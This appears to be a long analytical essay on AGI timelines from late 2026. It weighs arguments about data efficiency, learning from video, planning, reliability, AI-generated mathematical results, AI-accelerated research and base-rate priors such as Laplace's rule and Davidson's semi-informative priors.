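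The general training still takes far more language than a child hears. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is over 100,000 times as much. The BabyLM Challenge allows at most 100 million words in its main track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that, on the organisers' tests, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly concern grammar and simple comprehension, so they don't show that 100 million words would be enough to learn law or chemistry, which people learn from a modest number of books.

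Newer work measures efficiency on reasoning tasks. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, trained without any text. It trained for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million adjustable numbers, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder's LLM, by comparison, has 176 billion adjustable numbers.

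Vakde, who considers data efficiency the most important problem in AI, points out that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test. The small models therefore show that present methods can learn to combine concepts from very few examples, but not that a model can acquire a wide range of concepts from as little data as a child needs. None of this work has produced an AI that matches the LLMs of its time with hundreds or thousands of times less training data, which TsviBT proposed as a sign of a real change.

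AGI may not need to learn efficiently. Where text is plentiful or a computer can simulate the task, inefficient learning takes more money and electricity but still works. It is a problem for skills like psychotherapy, where there are few recordings to learn from. A developer would hope that broad training on other material makes it quick to learn such a skill, as it does with a new ARC game.

### Learning from video

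Learning from video means learning how the world works by watching it, as LLMs do by reading. An LLM picks its next token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, whereas even a tiny ARC-AGI-3 screen, with 64 × 64 cells and 16 colours, has 16^4096 possible states, a number with more than 4,900 digits. In real video, most of what changes between frames, such as leaves moving in the wind, is also unpredictable and unimportant.

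Bouchard treated the huge number of possible video frames as a barrier. The barrier is smaller than it sounds, because commercial video generators already produce convincing clips by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, without listing the possible frames. But a model can generate a realistic glass of water without being able to predict what will happen if someone tips it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in 2025 to build such systems, favours a different method, joint-embedding prediction. One network turns the visible part of a video into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as an abstract description. Another network predicts the embedding of the hidden part, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the real embedding. The system can leave out the leaves because it doesn't have to reproduce them. It could also make prediction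 trivial by giving every video the same embedding, so designers have to add safeguards. If the predictions account for the system's own actions, the result is a world model, which lets a robot compare the likely outcomes of several movements before choosing one.

In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a system of this type. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that had contributed none of the recordings, and succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Meta also published IntPhys 2, a test made up of pairs of videos, one of which breaks a basic law of physics, for example by showing an object vanish behind a screen. People were nearly always right, while most models did no better than chance on complex scenes. These figures are eighteen months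 old, which is a long time in AI, but they directly measure the ability Bouchard described.

In July 2026 LeCun was still pointing out that no machine learns to drive as easily as a teenager, who needs about 20 hours of practice, or to clear a dinner table as easily as a ten-year-old, who needs no special training. He attributes the difference to how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. A large LLM's training text is about the same size, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. The comparison overstates how much the child has to learn from, because most of what the eyes take in hardly changes from one moment to the next. But it makes plausible the idea that a lot of ordinary physical knowledge is never written down.

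Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, so the argument from cars is weaker than it was. The taxis rely on detailed maps, extra sensors and huge amounts of recorded driving, and don't need to learn the way a teenager does. Engineers could conceivably automate many physical jobs in the same way, one at a time and at great expense. Davidson's definition leaves out robots, so an AI might meet it with even less physical skill. ARC-AGI-3 is a visual game, but an agent can receive its grids as lists of colour numbers and process them as text. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to do nearly all valuable work cheaply, so under their definition AI's limited physical skill remains one of the best reasons to expect a long wait.

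### Hierarchical planning

Hierarchical planning is hard because the planner has to keep the overall goal in mind while working on details several levels down. The closest common measure is METR's time horizon, since longer tasks usually contain more levels. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

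In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Early in 2026 Cotra put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update showed some abilities still improving exponentially, and the original trend was a doubling every four months. At that rate, a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to about 60 hours by late November. The 80% horizon would be around 11 hours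 if it is still between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. These are extrapolations from a noisy starting point, so the true figures could be very different.

The time a task takes people isn't an even measure of its difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons took less improvement in ability than it suggested, but the growth since GPT-5 has been in the range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

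A bigger doubt is that success on test tasks may not carry over to real work. A test task comes with complete instructions and a clear standard of success, while much of the planning in a real project is deciding what to aim for. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the models' general benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from that step. But OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also suggests a gap. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help.

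When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a later assessment, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

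However, AI has now helped to complete at least one enormous nested project. VentureBeat reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude developed the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly six weeks, and that it ran to about 17 million lines of computer code in some 175,000 files. Proofs on this scale consist of results that depend on other results, many levels deep. They are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs have made no progress on hierarchical planning. But they do have an advantage over most projects, because a computer can check each part separately and catch an error in one file before it affects the next.

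An agent that can write its plan down, divide the work and test the pieces may therefore not need to plan as humans do, with one mind holding the purpose throughout. The unsolved part of planning seems to be choosing sensible goals when the instructions are vague.

### Reliability

Long tasks may require a standard as high as Bouchard's 99.999% reliability because errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task. With 99.999% reliability at each step, its chance would be 99.9%.

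Time horizons give a rough idea of how far current agents are from Bouchard's standard. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, and its 50% horizon is T. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/T). Its 80% horizon is about T/3, its 99% horizon T/69 and its 99.999% horizon about T/69,000. For Opus 4.6, with T at 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes and the 99.999% horizon is under a second. This method probably overestimates the horizons at higher reliability, since it gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and the measured figure was 25.

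Checking an agent's work and retrying after failures can make it much more reliable. If an agent succeeds nine times out of ten, and a perfect check catches every failure, five independent attempts bring the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%. Mediocre reliability is therefore not a great obstacle in mathematics or in much programming. Checking helps less with a summary of a long financial document, because finding the errors means reading the document again. Separate attempts may also share a mistake, in which case repetition adds very little.

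A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can stop and ask, which would be almost as useful as being right. The firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this ability with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

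These rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly gets about 24% of all the questions wrong if its hallucination rate is 59%, and less than 2% wrong if the rate is 4%. A model that never guessed would score zero. Still, the wide range among leading models of the same season suggests that developers can reduce frequent guessing with methods they already have. GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, had the highest rate of the four, so the ability to solve new problems doesn't by itself make a model reliable.

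AA-Omniscience covers only facts, but a worker also has to act. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group would expect of an employee, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capability. Organisations use reviews and second signatures to contain human employees' mistakes, and AGI could rely on similar arrangements wherever checking a job takes less work than doing it. In November 2026 that still wasn't true of many ordinary tasks.

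### Can LLMs have new ideas?

Three mathematical results from 2026 refute Bouchard's claim that no LLM had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field.

The first came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if you draw points on a sheet of paper, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it grows faster than he thought. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

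By July 2026, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take one point to another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map passes a simple test showing that it is reversible near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

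The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released in November. VentureBeat reported that the organisations that maintain Lean, the software that checked the proof, certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Because Alpöge worked with Claude throughout, the proof shows less clearly than the unit distance result what an AI can think of by itself.

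The best sceptical reply is that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can check the answers. Automatic checking provides the rewards used to train reasoning models, and it lets a trained model try a vast number of approaches to an open problem and easily discard the failures. Other kinds of thinking can't be checked this way. A historian can't run a program to find out whether an interpretation is sound, and a manager may wait years to learn whether a strategy was wise.

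METR's November results support the reply. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Physics provides a similar contrast. In the same month as the Riemann proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra to produce an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists still dispute the proposal, and no software can settle the argument.

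Even in mathematics, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic released a proof in November about two classes of algebraic problem, it acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the informal claims.

Even so, the reply doesn't save Bouchard's claim, which covered every academic field and made no exception for checkable answers. Checkability also only partly explains the Jacobian counterexample, because a checker can't suggest good candidates, and Tao's remark about brute force implies that the search must have had some direction. There are also signs of discovery outside mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records a history professor's account of how GPT-6.2 Astra identified the maker of an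 anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The model took 22 minutes, used public sources and found an archival document that was new to the research. This is only one case, and a scholar can check the identification against the archive, but no automatic grader could have guided the model to that document.

The reply is more persuasive if narrowed to the claim that AI is now inventive where good answers are easy to recognise, with little evidence yet that it is inventive elsewhere. This limit matters a great deal for whether present systems are close to AGI. It matters less for whether somebody will find the missing ideas, because good answers are easier to recognise in machine learning than in history, though harder than in mathematics. A researcher with a new method for continual learning can train a model and measure how much it remembers, although the trial takes far more resources than checking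 a proof and the measurement may miss what people care about.

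## How long a missing breakthrough takes to find and build

Premise 4 covers both the time until someone has the missing idea and the time it takes to turn that idea into a working system, which can be longer. A team that worked out how to achieve continual learning tomorrow would still have to get the method running on real hardware, discover what it breaks and train a large system with it. In October 2025 Bouchard argued that this development time would almost certainly rule out AGI by 2032, even if the idea came soon.

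### Seven years from first paper to AGI

A paradigm is the basic method behind a generation of AI systems. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, expected a new paradigm to overtake LLMs eventually, but thought it "extremely unlikely" that one could go from conception to working AGI within seven years. The post's one supporting reason was the price of experiments. A common guess is that the human brain does about a billion billion operations a second, roughly what each of the top three supercomputers could do. A company can afford such a machine to run a product, but most researchers can't afford one to keep testing strange ideas that may fail.

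Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He doesn't think LLMs will become AGI either, so the dispute was only about how fast something else could arrive. He argued that the progress of LLMs would have seemed extremely unlikely in 2018. By his account, the paradigm then consisted of a paper or two, and almost nobody took it seriously. Within seven years, people had put hundreds of billions of dollars into it and written 40,000 papers about it. The best AI of 2018 couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test, but by then LLMs could pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

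Byrnes thought the next paradigm might develop faster still, because researchers now have much more computing power, better software and many experts in running programs across large numbers of chips. Another commenter, titotal, objected that engineers had tuned most of this for the current paradigm, and that a new one would probably hit bottlenecks of its own. Byrnes agreed that only some of it would carry over. He gave the example of software that companies developed for cloud computing, which later proved useful to AI researchers too.

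Bouchard answered that the history of LLMs, if anything, supported the opposite conclusion. After seven years, LLMs still weren't AGI, and people who expected them to become AGI soon mostly allowed another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. And if LLMs are a dead end, as Byrnes believes, their progress shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but it doesn't show that seven years is enough to reach AGI.

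Byrnes did not mean the comparison as proof. He distinguished two claims about the chance of getting from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. The strong claim is that the chance is below 10%, and the weak claim is that it is below 90%. He accepted the weak claim, but Bouchard's post depended on the strong one, and Byrnes found no defence of it in the reply. His own starting point was about 50%, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

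Bouchard then conceded that the view was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI", and gave an example of a breakthrough that took longer. Bouchard dates backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each number in a neural network, to 1970. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded most of the field to take deep learning seriously, came about forty years later. Bouchard also suspected that anyone who had already written the crucial paper probably couldn't get funding to pursue it.

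Two days later Bouchard added the timelines of two researchers with their own plans for AGI. LeCun published his plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more, which makes at least twelve years from publication. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also published a plan in 2022. He gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though it isn't clear whether he meant building AGI or only knowing how to build it. Bouchard regarded both dates as ambitions and expected the work to take longer.

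These cases are weak support for a tiny probability. One chance in four over eight years is too high to call "extremely unlikely", even after a large discount for optimism. LeCun's minimum would put AGI in 2034, which is too late for Bouchard's deadline but seven years before the end of a window closing in 2041. An idea from 2022 could take nineteen years to develop and still fall within that window. The forty-year case is more serious, but much of that delay was spent waiting for equipment. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards and learned from more than a million labelled photographs, and nobody in 1970 had comparable hardware or data. The equipment for the next paradigm might already exist, or the paradigm might need something that today's chips do badly.

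Each of these intervals also depends on the starting point chosen. Counted from 1970, LLMs took 55 years instead of seven. Byrnes pointed out that many groups have worked on unfashionable approaches for years or even decades, and that one of them may already have the right idea. He agreed that the whole process takes far longer than seven years, but doubted that it takes that long from the last obscure paper before the results become too impressive to ignore.

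Bouchard thought it basically unknowable whether anybody had already conceived the right paradigm ("Yeah, maybe. Who knows?") and noted that the post had never put a number on the step from conception to AGI. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with an overall probability of less than one in a thousand. Someone who doesn't know whether the work began ten years ago can't be almost certain that it won't finish in the next seven. Byrnes said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if the figure had been "less than 20%".

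His last example was Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away and achieved it in two. The story shows that an inventor can be badly wrong about his own work. Neither it nor the story of backpropagation shows how often this happens, because each was chosen to support the argument of the person telling it.

### Six ideas in a row or six at once

TsviBT suggested an Erlang model, in which ideas arrive at random, and it makes the assumptions easier to see. If each idea takes ten years on average, a single idea has a 78% chance of arriving within fifteen years. Six ideas that must come one after another have a 0.4% chance, because together they take sixty years on average.

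The waits overlap if researchers can look for all six ideas at once. Each idea then has its own 78% chance, and multiplying the six chances together gives 22%. That is about fifty times higher than if researchers had to find one idea before starting on the next, even though the ideas are just as hard to find.

The table adds two variations. In the first, each idea takes five years instead of ten. In the second, each idea still takes ten years, but engineers then need exactly seven more years to build the system, which leaves eight of the fifteen years for the search.

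| Missing ideas | Ten years each | Five years each | Ten years each, then seven to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78% | 95% | 55% |
| Three in sequence | 19% | 58% | 5% |
| Six in sequence | 0.4% | 8% | 0.02% |
| Six in parallel | 22% | 74% | 3% |

All the figures are probabilities of AGI within fifteen years, assuming nothing else is missing. They range from near certainty to about one in 5,000, and nothing known about intelligence rules out either end. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or in what order they must come, and the probability depends largely on both.

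A forecaster can therefore reach a probability as low as Bouchard's this way, but only by being sure that six ideas are missing, that they must be found one after another, that each takes ten years on average, and that a long period of engineering follows. Doubt about any one of these assumptions raises the probability considerably. For example, someone who is sure of the six ideas and the ten years, but thinks a strict order and a completely parallel search are equally likely, should give AGI within fifteen years a probability of 11% before allowing any time for engineering.

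Bouchard lists six problems, but solving them could take more or fewer than six new ideas. A system that learned a concept properly from three examples would be progress on both data efficiency and generalisation, and would probably be more reliable too. Continual learning, however, might need three separate discoveries. The order in which to solve the problems isn't obvious either. Planning a meal in a strange kitchen seems to require some understanding of physical objects, which an AI might get from video, but researchers can work on planning in software before AI has that understanding.

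The model also assumes that the search stays at a constant speed. If AI made the search twice as fast from now on, ideas that would have taken ten years would take five. The chance of finding three ideas in sequence within fifteen years would then rise from 19% to 58%, and the chance of finding six would rise from 0.4% to 8%.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on this is METR's study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

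The published part of the estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

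METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold increase due to AI, the main reason they brought their forecasts forward.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most want for judging premise 4. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop research accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating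 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

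OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published later the same month, instead measures how often agents finish a piece of research work that somebody has given them. It gives the company's own estimates for March and October.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided in March 2026 | Finished unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
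| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate, because the mix of tasks also changed. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users.

Even so, the rise counts against the prediction in Bouchard's October 2025 post that performance on agentic tasks was unlikely to improve rapidly because no large collection of training data existed for them. The intuition about seven years came from watching the same field, so it deserves less weight after that missed prediction.

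The change looks steeper at Anthropic. The company calculates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure, which makes the figure less reliable than METR's index.

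### Faster engineering and new ideas

None of these measurements shows that anyone is finding new paradigms faster. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argued in October that people inside the companies are seeing an enormous acceleration in engineering and concluding too much from it. He fully expects AI to become superhuman at running programs across many chips within a few years. Experiments will then be far easier, he wrote, but this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature".

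Lambert's reason is that the results of much of this engineering can be measured. An agent can test how quickly a chip processes training data, or how much an answer costs, and keep the changes that help. He even thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate research on the design and training data of the current class of models within two to three years. But an agent could make an LLM cheaper or improve its test scores without finding what LLMs lack.

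The work that AI can't yet speed up may also come to take up most of researchers' time. If they spend half their time on each project writing code, then even instantaneous coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one contributor described something similar in product development, where the team could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

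Checking results also takes time. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after it released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026. If agents produce candidate theories of learning at that rate, somebody will have to find the errors in those too, usually without a proof checker.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of AI progress already implies a much larger increase in the amount of research people get through. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows for a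 range of two to three times. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

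Her calculation supports both sides. If AI lets a researcher do ten days' work in one, and a person could reach the missing idea mostly by thinking, the wait might become far shorter. But the calculation also implies that a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power, which has not grown tenfold. An unfamiliar paradigm would presumably need many experiments.

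How much Lambert's objection changes the probability depends on how the wait is split between finding the missing ideas and building with them. The earlier estimate of 5% assumed three missing ideas, found one after another at an average of ten years each, followed by seven years of engineering.

| What AI makes twice as fast | Probability of AGI within 15 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Building only | 11% |
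| Finding only | 22% |
| Finding and building | 40% |

If Lambert is right that AI helps only with engineering, the probability roughly doubles but stays low. It rises more than that only if AI also helps with the ideas.

There is a little evidence that AI has begun to contribute research ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgement, though one had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

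All of these ideas were improvements to LLMs. They are evidence against the view that AI can only carry out instructions, but we can't tell from them whether AI can help replace the paradigm it belongs to.

### Can AGI invent itself?

Bouchard's more basic objection to forecasts that rely on AI speeding up AI research is that AGI cannot invent itself. If the remaining problems take general intelligence to solve, any AI able to solve them would already be AGI.

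This is a good reply to anyone who expects today's models to work out the rest alone. But the models could also shorten the wait by helping researchers work faster, and they don't need general intelligence for that because the researchers already have it. Chip designers have worked this way for decades, with software that couldn't come up with a processor but can arrange billions of transistors on one.

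*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes much the same division of labour. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The company hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. It warns, however, that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks.

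Bouchard's definition of AGI also makes the problem look more circular than it is, because an AI could be extremely useful in a laboratory while falling well short of human data efficiency. Nuño Sempere, another commenter on Bouchard's post, went further, writing that AI could automate all human labour with less data efficiency than Bouchard required. Sempere may be too optimistic about all labour, but machine learning research has plenty of written material for an AI to learn from and experiments that return a score.

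An AI might therefore help to find an ability that it doesn't have. The small ARC-AGI model that Vakde trained for 67 cents is an attempt to learn from very little data, and at that price $1,000 would pay for nearly 1,500 training runs. An agent could try a different change in each run and keep the ones that worked, even if it couldn't learn from so little data itself and didn't understand why the changes helped. A researcher would still have to find out whether any of the improvements also worked in a larger model, and whether they improved learning in general or only the solving of coloured grids.

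## Estimates from base rates when the route is unknown

Nobody knows how many ideas AGI still needs, so any estimate based on the number of missing ideas is partly a guess. A forecaster can instead ignore the route and start from the time already spent. If a friend has been writing a novel for ten years, you can doubt, without having read a page, that he will finish it this month. AI researchers have been trying to build AGI for about seventy years, and there is a standard way to turn that record into a probability.

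### Laplace's rule of succession

The most obvious estimate is the share of past years in which somebody succeeded. For AGI that is zero out of seventy, but the same method would in 1902 have ruled out the aeroplane. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how Laplace avoided an estimate of zero by adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). After seventy years, it is 1 in 72, or 1.4%.

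The imaginary trials stand for complete ignorance. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each failure makes the higher values less plausible.

Davidson applied the rule to AGI. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, to 2020. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is then 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

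Davidson thinks this is too high because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, from 83% for two-year trials to 99% for monthly ones, although the researchers would be doing the same work.

Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were themselves very optimistic, hoping that ten men could make a significant advance in two months. He also showed that the length of a trial makes little difference once enough time has passed. Assuming no AGI before 2028, he got a 10.4% chance of AGI between 2028 and 2036 by counting years and 10.2% by counting days. Davidson replied that the organisers' optimism was some reason for a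 high starting probability, but not for one as high as 50%. Even the quick and dramatic successes he had listed took more than fifty years on average, and his list left out the projects that failed.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying, which reflects how hard the problem looked before anyone began. The others are the number of virtual (imaginary) successes, the start date, and what counts as a trial.

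The mathematics is simplest with one virtual success, Davidson's usual choice. If there are b imaginary failures, the first-trial probability is 1/(b + 1). After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (b + n + m).

Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1. The formula gives even odds of success within the first b years, which makes the choice of b easier to think about. A first-trial probability of 1/300 corresponds to a b of 299, meaning that a well-informed person in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

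| First-trial probability | Years to even odds, as judged in 1956 | AGI from 2020 to 2036 | AGI from 2026 to 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Seventy years of failure only slightly lower the estimate of someone who expected a long wait from the start. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI within fifteen years was 4.8% when research began and is 3.9% after seventy years without success.

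Davidson bases his central figure of 1/300 on several classes of past event, though he considers all of these arguments fairly weak. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but the list contains only successes, so he chose a more cautious 25% chance of success within the first century, which corresponds to 1/300. He also assumes that two earlier developments changed work and society about as much as AGI might, which suggests a figure below 1/130. Mathematicians have resolved notable conjectures, the class he finds least informative, at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

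The rate for conjectures shows how such a figure can go out of date. At the start of 2026, it would have put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that year at about 0.6%, or 0.3% after allowing for 166 years of failure. The proof that VentureBeat reported came in November. AI had sped up the search, which a rate taken from earlier centuries couldn't reflect. This is one hand-picked example, but AI could also speed up the search for new AI methods.

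The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. With 1 virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/200. With 10 it falls only to 1/110, and with 0.1 it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little if the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

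The start date seems to matter more. People have always wanted to escape work, so the count of failures could start in 5000 BC. That would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%, but hardly any technical progress took place in most of those roughly seven thousand years. Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the period before 1956 was equivalent to only 139 to 220 modern years. With that weighting, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5–7%, even with Laplace's 50% for the first trial.

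### Counting researchers and computing power

If each calendar year counts as one trial, a year in which ten people work on AI counts as much as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because ideas tend to get harder to find.

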